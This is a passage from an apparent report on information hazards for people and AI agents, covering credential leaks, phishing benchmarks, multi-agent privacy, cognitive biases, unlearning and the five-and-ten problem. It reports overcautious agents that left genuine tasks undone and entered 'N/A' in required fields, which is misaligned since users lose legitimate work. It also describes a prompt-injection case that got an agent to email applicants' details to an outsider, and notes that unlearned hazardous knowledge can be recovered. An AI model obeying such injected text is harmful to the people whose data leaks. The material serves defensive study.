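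Secrets can still reach the model by accident. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026) examined 17,022 downloadable skills and found that 520 of them, about 3 per cent, had problems that could leak credentials. Nearly three quarters of the problems came from debugging messages. A programmer may print a password while testing a skill, and agent software feeds whatever the skill prints into the model's context window.

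In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a credential vault made by their own company. They looked for the credential in places the agent's code could read, and sent requests to unrelated websites to see whether the vault would attach it. All 16 checks gave the expected secure result. But one connection didn't work because the vault put the credential in the wrong part of the request.

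The vault also didn't narrow what a credential allows. An agent that never sees the token for a company's files can still delete them if the token permits it. The agent therefore also needs least privilege, meaning only the permissions its task requires.

### Leaks prevented and work left undone

Agents that hold credentials often give them to the wrong website. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models invented account details and tested them on fake login pages and matching genuine ones. In some tests, the user asked the agent to log in. In others, the agent only had to sort an inbox that contained either a phishing email or a genuine request. The table shows results for six of the models.

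| Model | Asked to log in: leaked (%) | Asked to log in: genuine tasks not done (%) | Sorting an inbox: leaked (%) | Sorting an inbox: genuine tasks not done (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6 | 0.1 | 9.4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9 | 9.4 | 20.3 | 59.4 |
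| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 44.3 |

The agents leaked less when sorting an inbox, but largely because they did less overall. Most models avoided this trade-off when given better information. When the researchers supplied the official web address and told the agent to compare it with the page, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9 to 22.4 per cent, and it completed more of the genuine tasks.

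Agents often checked the website's name but ignored an unencrypted connection, over which others could read the password. A go-between program that adds passwords only to encrypted requests to the right address should prevent this mistake and keep passwords from going to the wrong site, even if the model misjudges the page.

Personal details are harder to withhold because the agent has to read and use many of them. A filter on the user's device can remove some of them from a web page before the agent sees it. *Minim* (2026) describes a filter that kept only about 12 per cent of a page's elements, including almost all of those the agent needed to act on.

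An agent may also disclose private information when it searches for details the user left out. Suppose a user asks an agent to return a purchase and provides the item, the date and the reason. If the shop's form has a field for something else, the agent may search the user's account for it, then submit other private details it finds there. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an average unauthorised disclosure rate of about 37 per cent in tests of this kind.

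When agents were given strict instructions about which sources to use and which fields to fill in, the share of tasks they completed without such disclosures rose from 10.3 to 23.3 per cent. But their overall completion rate fell to 29.8 per cent. The paper gives the original rate as 41.1 per cent in one place and 52.8 per cent in another. Some agents became so cautious that they entered "N/A" in required fields.

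Checking the form just before submission worked much better. A second model deleted optional entries that didn't come from material the user had provided. In tests with three models, this cut unnecessary disclosures about the user from 32.4 to 1.2 per cent and disclosures about other people from 43.9 to 1.4 per cent. The task completion rate stayed at 65 per cent. But the check never deleted required entries, so a dishonest website might get around it by marking more fields as required.

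### Dividing work among agents

Several agents can share a task much as members of an organisation do, with each given only the information it needs for its part. In an example from *MNC* (2026), personal agents know why their users are busy, but the agent arranging a meeting needs only a time that suits everyone.

AI agents tend to pass on too much. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compared single agents with pairs in which one agent delegated work to the other. Private data appeared unnecessarily in 43.2 per cent of the single agents' final answers and 27.2 per cent of the pairs'. Including the messages between the paired agents and their shared memory raised the pairs' figure to 68.9 per cent. In one medical case, the appointment confirmation contained no unnecessary private data, but the message between the agents contained the patient's complete record.

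In a smaller test, a filter on messages and memory cut these internal leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent. Task success also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent, mostly on tasks where the agents needed to share the data. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Even well-kept compartments can fail if an attacker questions several agents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes how an attacker can learn something private by combining answers that are harmless on their own. One agent might reveal which employee has a certain staff number, and another might reveal that the person with that number booked a hospital visit.

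Dividing the work among agents can also open a path for prompt injection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents, each using the CaMeL defence described earlier, in which one model plans the task before another reads any untrusted material. One agent fetched job applicants' details from a database where the researchers had hidden a malicious instruction. The coordinating agent included a summary of the results in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the details to an outsider.

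The remedy was to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without a defence, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own defence, and never with the separate channels. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the test attacks were probably too weak to show what a determined attacker could do.

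The protected teams completed fewer ordinary tasks, though the loss was smaller for the strongest models. Most failures happened because CaMeL fixes the plan before reading the data, so an agent couldn't add a step that turned out to be necessary after a search.

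## Bad news, spoilers and other harms of belief itself

The hazards described so far cause harm through someone's actions, as when a robber targets a person who knows a secret or a writer gives up after learning a discouraging fact. Bad news can hurt a person even if they do nothing about it and nobody threatens them.

Bostrom calls this a psychological reaction hazard and describes three forms of it. The simplest is disappointment. Another is the spoiler, which destroys fun that depends on suspense. When Bostrom's father missed a football match because of work, he would avoid news of the result until he could watch the repeat, but Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen the match live, could never resist hinting at who had won. In the third form, information sours a person's whole outlook. Someone who learns a great deal about people's worst motives may become cynical, and Nietzsche warned that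 too much history could weaken the zest for life.

### Whether a dying mother is better off not knowing

Bostrom imagines a woman on her deathbed whose only son has just died in a distant war. She will spend her last days in despair if the letter with the news arrives quickly, but die in peace if it is late. Avoiding bad news often only postpones the pain, because people eventually find out, but here a delay would prevent it.

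Whether the mother is better off without the letter depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about that. According to hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count, so she is better off if the letter never comes. Other theories treat knowing the truth about what matters most to her as part of a good life, so the truth might be better for her than false peace, even with the grief. On a third view, people are better off when they get what they want, so if she would want to know, the letter benefits her as well as hurting her.

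She may also need to change her will, and hiding bad news can make people trust one another less. Bostrom therefore claims only that the letter would be bad for her in one respect, which is enough to make it a hazard.

A belief-constituted value hazard is harm that would remain even if the knowledge caused no distress. Suppose a drug kept the mother calm while she read the letter. There would be no psychological reaction hazard, but if she had wanted above all to die without such knowledge, the letter would still deprive her of that. Bostrom's less serious examples are details of our friends' bowel movements and our parents' sex lives, which can stop us from seeing them as we would like to. He also mentions privacy, but there the harm falls on the person whom others know about. Pure cases are hard to find because unwelcome knowledge usually feels bad too.

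### Why the hope of good news may not be enough

Good's theorem does not cover these harms because it values beliefs only as guides to action. A small model shows what changes when beliefs also affect how a person feels. Suppose a woman has a 50 per cent risk of an incurable inherited disease. Her well-being is 10 if she is sure she is free of it, 0 if she is sure she will get it, and h while she doesn't know. A test would give her 10 or 0 with equal probability, which is 5 on average. If the result would also help her make better plans, worth b on average, then

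value of the test = 5 + b − h

If h is 7, she should take the test only if the better plans are worth more than 2. If her well-being rose in proportion to her chance of being healthy, h would be 5, and the test would not lower her expected well-being.

Golman and colleagues explain that h will be above 5 for people who suffer more from a disappointment than they gain from an equally large pleasant surprise. They note that this theory predicts much more avoidance of information than researchers observe. In one experiment, people paid to learn a fact that could not affect which choice was best for them. Curiosity may explain this.

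People may also refuse information for reasons other than how it would make them feel. Golman and colleagues distinguish hedonic motives, such as avoiding pain, from strategic ones, such as protecting one's resolve or bargaining position. They count someone as actively avoiding information only if the person knows it is available and would refuse it even if it were free.

An experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff met this standard by offering people tests for the two types of herpes virus. Five per cent gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for type 1, and 16 per cent did so for type 2, which most considered more serious. A survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV is harder to interpret. Of those who had been tested, 18 per cent never returned for the result, but only 23 per cent of these said they had been afraid of it. Some of the others may not have wanted to admit fear, but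 many probably had different reasons.

### Testing for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an incurable brain disease that gradually impairs movement, thinking and behaviour. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 60, and each child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it. Since 1993, most healthy adults at risk have been able to learn from a direct genetic test whether they will develop the disease, although no treatment can slow it.

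*22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* (Baig, Strong and colleagues, 2016) counted 9,407 such tests in the United Kingdom between 1993 and 2014, and estimated that 17.4 per cent of adults with a 50 per cent risk had taken one. No register lists everyone at risk, so the researchers estimated the size of that group from the number of people with the disease. Estimates from other countries range from 5 to 44.7 per cent, partly because methods differ. The highest, from Slovenia, covers only people doctors had already identified as at risk.

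Not all of the other 82.6 per cent refused to know. Some had probably never heard that a relative had the disease, and others may have found it hard to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Fear is one of several reasons for declining. The clinical primer *Huntington's disease* says that people decline mainly because no treatment slows the disease. In a study that Golman and colleagues describe, 33 to 47 per cent of people were willing to take a genetic test when there was no treatment, and 80 to 93 per cent when there was one. In the model, a treatment raises b.

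People who do take the test often want relief from not knowing. Among 4,743 people whose reasons the clinics recorded, 70.5 per cent wanted to reduce uncertainty and 57.7 per cent wanted to plan for the future. For them, h may be below 5.

People who avoid the test may have a high h because they are optimistic. Golman and colleagues cite research showing that untested people at risk make much the same life decisions as people who have tested negative. This may make them happier now, but those who carry the gene are planning for a healthy future they will not have.

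### Investors who look away

Investors can easily check their accounts, so researchers can tell from their logins when they prefer not to look. In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) studied daily logins to accounts at the American investment company Vanguard in 2007 and 2008, and found that logins fell by 9.5 per cent after market declines. They call this the ostrich effect, though they note that a much smaller study had found mixed results.

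Investors may look less often partly because they might overreact, as suggested earlier. But investors who held only bonds, and so had escaped the losses, looked more often when the stock market fell. This fits a wish to avoid pain and enjoy good news. Avoidance may still have practical benefits, since investors who looked less in falling markets also traded less in them, which may have kept them from selling in a panic.

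Looking at bad news can be unpleasant even when you already know it. In *Attention Utility* (2025), Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues analysed about 97,400 accounts at a British online broker. In the days after buying a stock, investors were 3.7 percentage points more likely to log in if it had risen the day before than if it had not. The pattern continued at weekends, when prices could not change. Investors who had logged in on Saturday were more likely to log in again on Sunday if their latest stock had gained on Friday.

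In a further experiment, the researchers emailed investors the recent performance of their largest holding and offered to pay them to answer questions about it. Investors whose stock had gained were 20.8 per cent more likely to accept. In a second experiment, doubling the payment affected acceptance less than whether the stock had gained or lost. Investors with losses already knew the bad news, so those who declined were turning down money to avoid thinking about it. This suggests that people can protect themselves partly by directing their attention elsewhere, although investors in the main study who stayed away from their accounts also neglected their other stocks.

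### Not wanting to know the future

In *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero asked representative samples of 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain whether they would want to know the answers to ten questions. The table shows the German results.

| Question | Would not want to know (%) |
| --- | --- |
| What will your partner die of? | 90.4 |
| When will your partner die? | 89.5 |
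| When will you die? | 87.7 |
| What will you die of? | 87.3 |
| Will your new marriage end in divorce? | 86.5 |
| How did the football match you recorded end? | 76.9 |
| What are you getting for Christmas? | 59.6 |
| Is there life after death? | 56.9 |
| Is the sapphire you bought on holiday genuine? | 48.6 |
| What sex is your unborn child? | 40.3 |

The Spanish results were similar overall, but more people wanted Christmas presents to be a surprise (69.2 per cent) and fewer wanted to wait to learn a child's sex (34.7 per cent). About 1 per cent of people in either country wanted to know everything.

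The researchers chose questions that seemed likely to make people prefer ignorance, so these figures do not show that people usually prefer it. Most of the questions about bad events were also hypothetical, since nobody can offer a reliable date of death. The sapphire question is a poor test because checking the stone would cost €50 and the buyer could not return it, so people may have refused simply to save money.

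Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain the answers by regret. They suggest that people compare the worst regret they might feel after learning something with the worst they might feel after staying ignorant, and choose the option with the smaller one. In their example, a 50-year-old would lose 50 units of life satisfaction by learning of an early death and gain 20 by learning of a long life. The worst regret from knowing is 50 and the worst from not knowing is 20, so the person prefers not to know.

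This rule ignores how likely each answer is. If the chance of an early death were 10 per cent and that of a long life 40 per cent, knowing would raise the person's satisfaction by an average of 0.4 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 3 units, and someone who cared about the average would want to know. As evidence for their theory, the researchers report that people who preferred a sure gain to a gamble were more likely to choose ignorance. The average difference was only 4 percentage points, so other motives probably matter too.

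### Whether bad news hurts as much as people expect

People tend to overestimate how strongly they will react to future events, so they may avoid news they could cope with. Golman and colleagues add that knowing the worst often causes less anxiety than suspecting it. They describe a study of patients whose bowel surgery left them with a bag to collect waste. Those whose operation was permanent became happier over six months, until they were about as happy as the general population. Those who might later have it reversed started out slightly happier but became steadily more miserable. The result suggests that hope can stop people from adapting, although the two groups differed in their medical prospects as well as their knowledge.

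People can also underestimate how much regret they will feel. Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, had some people lose a pricing game and others imagine losing it. Those who narrowly lost felt more regret than those who only imagined a narrow loss.

*Genetic testing for Huntington's disease* (Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues, 2025) includes accounts by two people who tested positive. One had lived with uncertainty like "a dark rain cloud". This person felt unsupported when the result came, and nobody offered further counselling. At a conference three months later, they discovered that the clinic had given them out-of-date information about symptoms. They later found the result motivating and were glad to have taken the test. The other, a man of 39, had thought more about old age in a few months than in his whole life before, and was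 using IVF to avoid passing on the gene. He said he would welcome any further test that told him more about his future.

Both had chosen to be tested, so their experience may not generalize to people who prefer not to know. *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease* reports that researchers have less evidence about how untested people fare, partly because these people may have little contact with health services. A positive result also leaves uncertainty, since it cannot predict exactly when symptoms will begin or how fast they will progress.

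### Choosing in advance what to hear

A person can avoid unwelcome news only by refusing it before learning what it is. If someone asked the dying mother whether she wanted to hear what had happened to her son, the question itself would alarm her. It would have been safer to ask her before he went to war. When James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, agreed to have his genome sequenced, he asked the scientists not to tell him about a gene that indicates the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

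How bad news is delivered may also matter, but theories differ on the best way to do it. Golman and colleagues describe one model in which the messenger should reveal bad news in small pieces, so that expectations fall gradually. In other models, each piece is another chance to be disappointed, so people should prefer to hear everything at once. In an experiment on learning the outcome of a lottery, about half the participants chose to receive the information in pieces over several days, which suggests that no single approach suits everyone.

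### Whether an AI could be harmed in this way

An AI agent can work less well after reading discouraging information, as the coding models did when they thought they were running out of room. Whether bad news could also harm the agent itself is a separate question. Anthropic has found internal patterns for emotions such as desperation that change Claude's behavior, but says this does not establish whether a model feels anything. When Claude writes about a frightened character, for example, the pattern for fear temporarily tracks the character's emotions, and a novelist can likewise represent a character's fear without being afraid.

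A model's own statements are also weak evidence about whether bad news distresses it. It learned from text in which people describe bad news as painful, so it could write a convincing account of distress whether or not it felt any.

As of late 2026, AI companies disagree about what to conclude. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, denies that AIs are conscious or suffer. If moral status requires consciousness, as many philosophers believe, his view implies that AIs lack it. If having preferences can be enough, an AI without consciousness might still have moral status.

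A psychological reaction hazard could harm an AI only if the AI had experiences that could be good or bad for it and the information made them worse. A spoiler, for example, could harm it only if it would otherwise have enjoyed the suspense. A belief-constituted value hazard could harm an AI without distressing it, but only if the AI had well-being that depended partly on what it believed or attended to. On the view that people are better off when they get what they want, learning something might harm an AI simply because it had a real preference not to know it.

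Claude tends to choose some activities over others when offered a pair, but it is unclear whether these choices express preferences that matter morally. Even if they do, preferring one task to another is different from preferring not to know something.

Comparing an agent's work with and without a piece of news would not reveal this kind of harm, because suffering might not affect its work, and the news might make its work worse even if it felt nothing. If AIs can suffer from bad news, clearing the news from the context window would not undo any distress they had already felt.

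## What decides whether a hazard carries over from people to AI

A hazard carries over from people to AI when its cause is also present in the AI system. The table lists the four main causes of the hazards described so far, with a way to check whether an AI system has each one.

| Cause | An AI system has it if | How to test for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finite processing | It must spend time, memory or attention on what it takes in | Give it more of whatever is scarce and see whether the harm shrinks |
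| The reactions of others | Others know or guess what it knows | Change what they believe while keeping its knowledge the same |
| Built-in human feeling | Something in it plays the part that pain, craving or suspense plays in people | No agreed test exists |
| Habits learned from human text | It learned from what people wrote | Change the training text while keeping the design the same |

Similar behaviour in people and AI is weak evidence of a shared cause. People often persist with a failing plan because they have already put effort into it, and psychologists have linked this to feeling responsible for the plan. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) looked for the same behaviour in models that search small collections of invented documents. Each model received a record of either ten unproductive search steps or ten neutral ones, then continued the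 search. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 87 per cent of trials after the neutral record, but in 23.5 per cent after the unproductive one. Seven other models also switched less often after the unproductive record, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and one showed no difference.

In a separate comparison, the researchers described the same earlier work either as the model's own or as a previous assistant's. This made no detectable difference, so responsibility for the earlier work does not seem to keep the models on the wrong path. A company might rescue a failing project by giving it to a new manager, but telling a model that someone else did the work probably won't help.

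### Why language models are not idealised minds

An idealised mind would escape what Bostrom calls neuropsychological hazards, because they come from how brains are built. One of his examples is a 1997 Japanese cartoon that showed an explosion as flashing light and sent 685 children to hospital. A language model cannot have a seizure, but it has its own weaknesses, such as changing its answer because of ten made-up words.

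The ideal agent in Good's theorem updates its beliefs correctly and then acts on them. A language model can update correctly but fail to act on the result. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* reports an investment experiment in which cues unrelated to the payoffs changed models' recommendations, even though their probability estimates stayed close to correct.

Models also pick up habits from the people whose writing they learn from. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then on examples of instructions and good responses. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) investigated which stage these habits come from. The researchers trained two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction examples as well as their own, then measured 32 biases. Models that shared the first stage of training had more similar biases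 than models that shared only the instruction examples.

This suggests that the biases come mainly from the original training. It doesn't prove that human text is responsible, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) traces biases partly to the training text and partly to later training on the judgements of human raters, who have biases themselves.

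A model can also copy a human bias from something it has just read. In *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026), Yechiam and Tarabeih offered GPT-4o coin tosses that would win $6 or lose various amounts, and calculated how heavily it weighed losses relative to gains, with 1 meaning equal weight. GPT-4o scored 1.09 without reading anything first. It scored 1.79 after reading the abstract of a review that reported strong loss aversion in people, even though the review presents loss aversion as a bias. After reading an abstract that reported almost no loss aversion, it scored 1.04.

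An accurate report about human error therefore made the model's choices worse. But the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided, so some of the copying may have come from following that instruction. In another experiment, GPT-4o and a Qwen model copied the reported behaviour of 43 people about as strongly as that of 10,583, which is harder to defend as a sensible use of evidence.

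### Where models lack a human bias or reverse it

Models' biases often point in a different direction from people's, which suggests that models don't simply absorb human habits. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on 30 management decisions covering six biases. Each decision came in a plain version and a version with an irrelevant feature added, such as an arbitrary number. Scores ran from −1 to 1 and were positive when the added feature shifted a model's answers in the same direction as it shifts people's.

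Only anchoring was clearly human-like, with an average score of 0.16. Framing, the effect of describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses, averaged −0.34, so the models changed their choices in the opposite direction to people. All seven models also showed the reverse of loss aversion, of sticking to a failing plan, and of favouring evidence for an existing belief. Each bias was tested with only five decisions, though, so those three results could be due to the particular decisions chosen. The models showed no tendency to judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind.

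A model's bias can run in the opposite direction from the human one and do as much harm, because an irrelevant detail still changes the choice. Someone who checks a model only for the human pattern would miss the reversed bias.

Other studies contradict Kraishan on framing. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used problems such as an outbreak that threatens 600 people, where the safe programme can be described as certain to save 200 or certain to let 400 die. All six models, like people, chose the safe option less often when the wording was about losses, by 27 to 79 percentage points. The outbreak problem is famous in psychology, so both the problem and the usual human answer may have been in the models' training text.

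In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between gambles. Models trained to reason at length were almost unaffected by framing and chose much like an agent maximising its average payoff. Ordinary conversational models were more sensitive to framing than people. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for most of the difference between the two kinds of model.

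Kraishan tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, as did Ge and colleagues. Framing reversed the models' choices in one study and hardly affected them in the other, so the tasks or the scoring must explain much of the disagreement. They may also explain the conflicting results on sticking to a failing plan. Kraishan's models showed the reverse of the human tendency in stories about managers, while Xiao and Yu's models showed the human tendency when their own history contained a failed search. Tests that use stories about managers may therefore reveal little about how an agent behaves in the middle of its own work.

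### Whether stronger models are less biased

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases and found that the average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8 to 57.3 per cent. Larger models tended to give fewer biased answers. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue instead that models amplify human biases, and do so more with each generation. They focus mainly on social biases, which may develop differently.

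Whether a hazard carries over from people to AI may depend on whether the bias behind it concerns beliefs or preferences. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2023 and 2024 classic psychology questions. On ten questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two rational answers, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash gave five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro gave ten. On six questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, the trend was the opposite. Claude 2 gave one human-like answer, Claude 3 Haiku gave three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus gave four.

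Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at working out statistical facts, while training on human feedback makes models' preferences more like people's. If so, progress should reduce hazards that come from updating beliefs wrongly sooner than those that come from a model's preferences.

Longer reasoning did not reduce bias in Kraishan's experiment, either between related models or within a single model. But the experiment covered only a narrow range of reasoning lengths. GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 reasoning tokens at every setting, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 on any decision.

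Stronger models can also do worse because they commit to an answer more often. Xiao and Yu swapped the order of two search results, one supporting the right answer and the other a wrong one. Putting the document that supported the wrong answer first raised the share of wrong answers by 33 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and by 45.5 for the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol declined to choose an answer in only 8 per cent of trials, compared with 41 per cent for Luna.

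When the models received all the evidence at once instead of searching for it, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from having to search with only three tool calls. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 never chose the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it also opened the right document, but did so 43 per cent of the time when it didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5 was wrong 66 per cent of the time even after opening the right document. More tool calls might prevent Opus 5's errors, but MiniMax would have to weigh the evidence differently.

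### Clearing, copying and restoring

Even when a hazard has the same cause in an AI agent as in people, the agent may have remedies that people lack. Its operator can clear the harmful text from its context window, have a disposable copy read the text first, or restore the agent to a state saved before it read the text.

Clearing the agent's history works well when the harm comes from the text itself. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, Qwen3-Next always found a productive line of search when it started with no history, so deleting the dead end should remove its effect. But the agent would also forget that the path was a dead end and might explore it again. A short note that the path failed could prevent this, although Xiao and Yu did not test whether the note itself would keep the agent on that path.

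A disposable copy of an AI agent can read a long or hostile document so that the main agent never reads it. The copy returns only a summary or the answer to a fixed question, and the operator then deletes the copy. Like any filter that is itself a language model, the copy can be distracted or deceived and pass its error on to the main agent.

A single copy also has the same poor judgement as the original. The bettor who misread the weather forecast one time in five lost 5 cents on average by hearing it, and would lose as much by following one copy's advice. If three copies voted and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only 10.4 per cent of the time, and the forecast would be worth about 9 cents. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

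An agent that knows its copy passes on good news and withholds bad news can also infer the bad news when it hears nothing. The copy should therefore send the same form of report whatever it finds, or report only on matters the agent needs for its task.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state undoes changes in it, including changes to its goals. The agent that has read the information should not decide whether to restore, because if it has given in to a temptation, it may no longer want to go back. Software outside the agent could restore it automatically after a set step.

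None of these remedies reverses effects outside the agent. Restoring the agent does not recall an email it has sent. It also does not reassure a partner who saw the agent open the envelope, unless the operator can prove that the information is gone.

### Knowledge in trained weights

Clearing a context window does not affect what a model learned in training. That knowledge is spread across its weights, and nobody can simply find one fact and delete it. Developers can go back to weights saved before the model learned the fact, but they lose everything it has learned since.

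Unlearning methods instead train or adjust a model so that it no longer produces certain knowledge. According to *KUDA* (2026), existing methods tend to obscure knowledge rather than remove it. The knowledge can come back when the model is given particular prompts, is trained further on material it was supposed to keep, or has its weights stored with less numerical precision. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes other studies in which training on related material brought back the forgotten knowledge.

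*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that unlearned knowledge can return because unlearning changes the dominant components of a model's internal representations, the directions in which they vary most, and later training easily reverses those changes. The paper proposes changing the minor components instead. In tests that included hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, this significantly reduced how much knowledge came back, though some could still return.

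How thorough unlearning has to be depends on the cause of the hazard. If a fact harms a model only by affecting its answers, suppressing the fact in ordinary use may be enough. If the harm comes from an attacker who wants the fact, or from a bargaining partner who suspects the model has it, a suppressed fact is still dangerous because someone might recover it.

### The five-and-ten problem

Some hazards involve neither human psychology nor an opponent. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either $5 or $10. The agent is a program that knows its own code and the rule for paying it, and it chooses by proving facts about its own action.

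1. It searches, up to some very large limit, for a proof of a statement S: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."
2. If it finds a proof, it takes the $5.
3. If it finds none, it takes the $10.

S looks false, so the agent should end up with $10. But in standard logic, "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get $0" counts as true, because the agent does not take the $10.

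Suppose S has a proof within the search limit. The agent will find it and take the $5. It then gets $5, which makes the first half of S true, and it doesn't take the $10, which makes the second half true too. So if S is provable, S is true.

The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning because it includes a description of the agent's code. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. With a high enough search limit, the agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5. Such a proof is called spurious, although it contains no error. Vladimir Slepnev constructed an agent that takes the $5 for this kind of reason, even though its proof system proves only true statements.

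The agent would have got $10 if it had never found the proof, so learning a truth left it worse off. S is true only because the agent acts on it. This breaks the independence condition of Good's theorem, so the theorem doesn't apply.

An agent that considered every proof about its options might find the correct one first and take the $10. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* notes that this is likely in simple cases but not guaranteed, and that a spurious proof becomes more likely as the agent's world gets more complicated.

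The "chicken rule" prevents the problem by making the agent do the opposite of what it proves it will do. In the version that *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* mentions, an agent that proves it will take the $5 takes the $10 instead. Suppose the agent checks for such proofs before doing anything else. Its proof system can easily prove from the payment rule that "if I take the $10, I get $10". If it could also prove S, it could prove that it will take the $5, because taking the $10 would mean getting both $10 and $0, which is impossible. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the $10, and the system would have proved something false.

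A proof system that proves only truths can't do that, so it can't prove S, as long as the agent's first check is thorough enough to catch the proof about its own choice. The agent finds no proof of S and takes the $10. With such a system, the chicken rule is never triggered, because its presence in the code stops the agent from proving its choice in advance. If the system did contain an error, however, the rule could be dangerous, because an agent that wrongly proved it would never take some disastrous action would immediately take it.

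An idealised agent with an oracle that can determine whether any program will ever stop does not need the chicken rule, so the problem seems to come at least partly from finite processing. However, today's language models do not normally make choices by searching for proofs about themselves.

A similar problem affects agents that estimate probabilities instead of looking for proofs. An agent that never takes the $10 gets no evidence about what would happen if it did, so a mistaken belief about it can last indefinitely. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a remedy in which the agent occasionally takes each action at random. If it takes the $5 one time in a hundred as part of this, it loses 5 cents per choice on average. The harm could be far greater if one of the actions it has to try cannot be undone.
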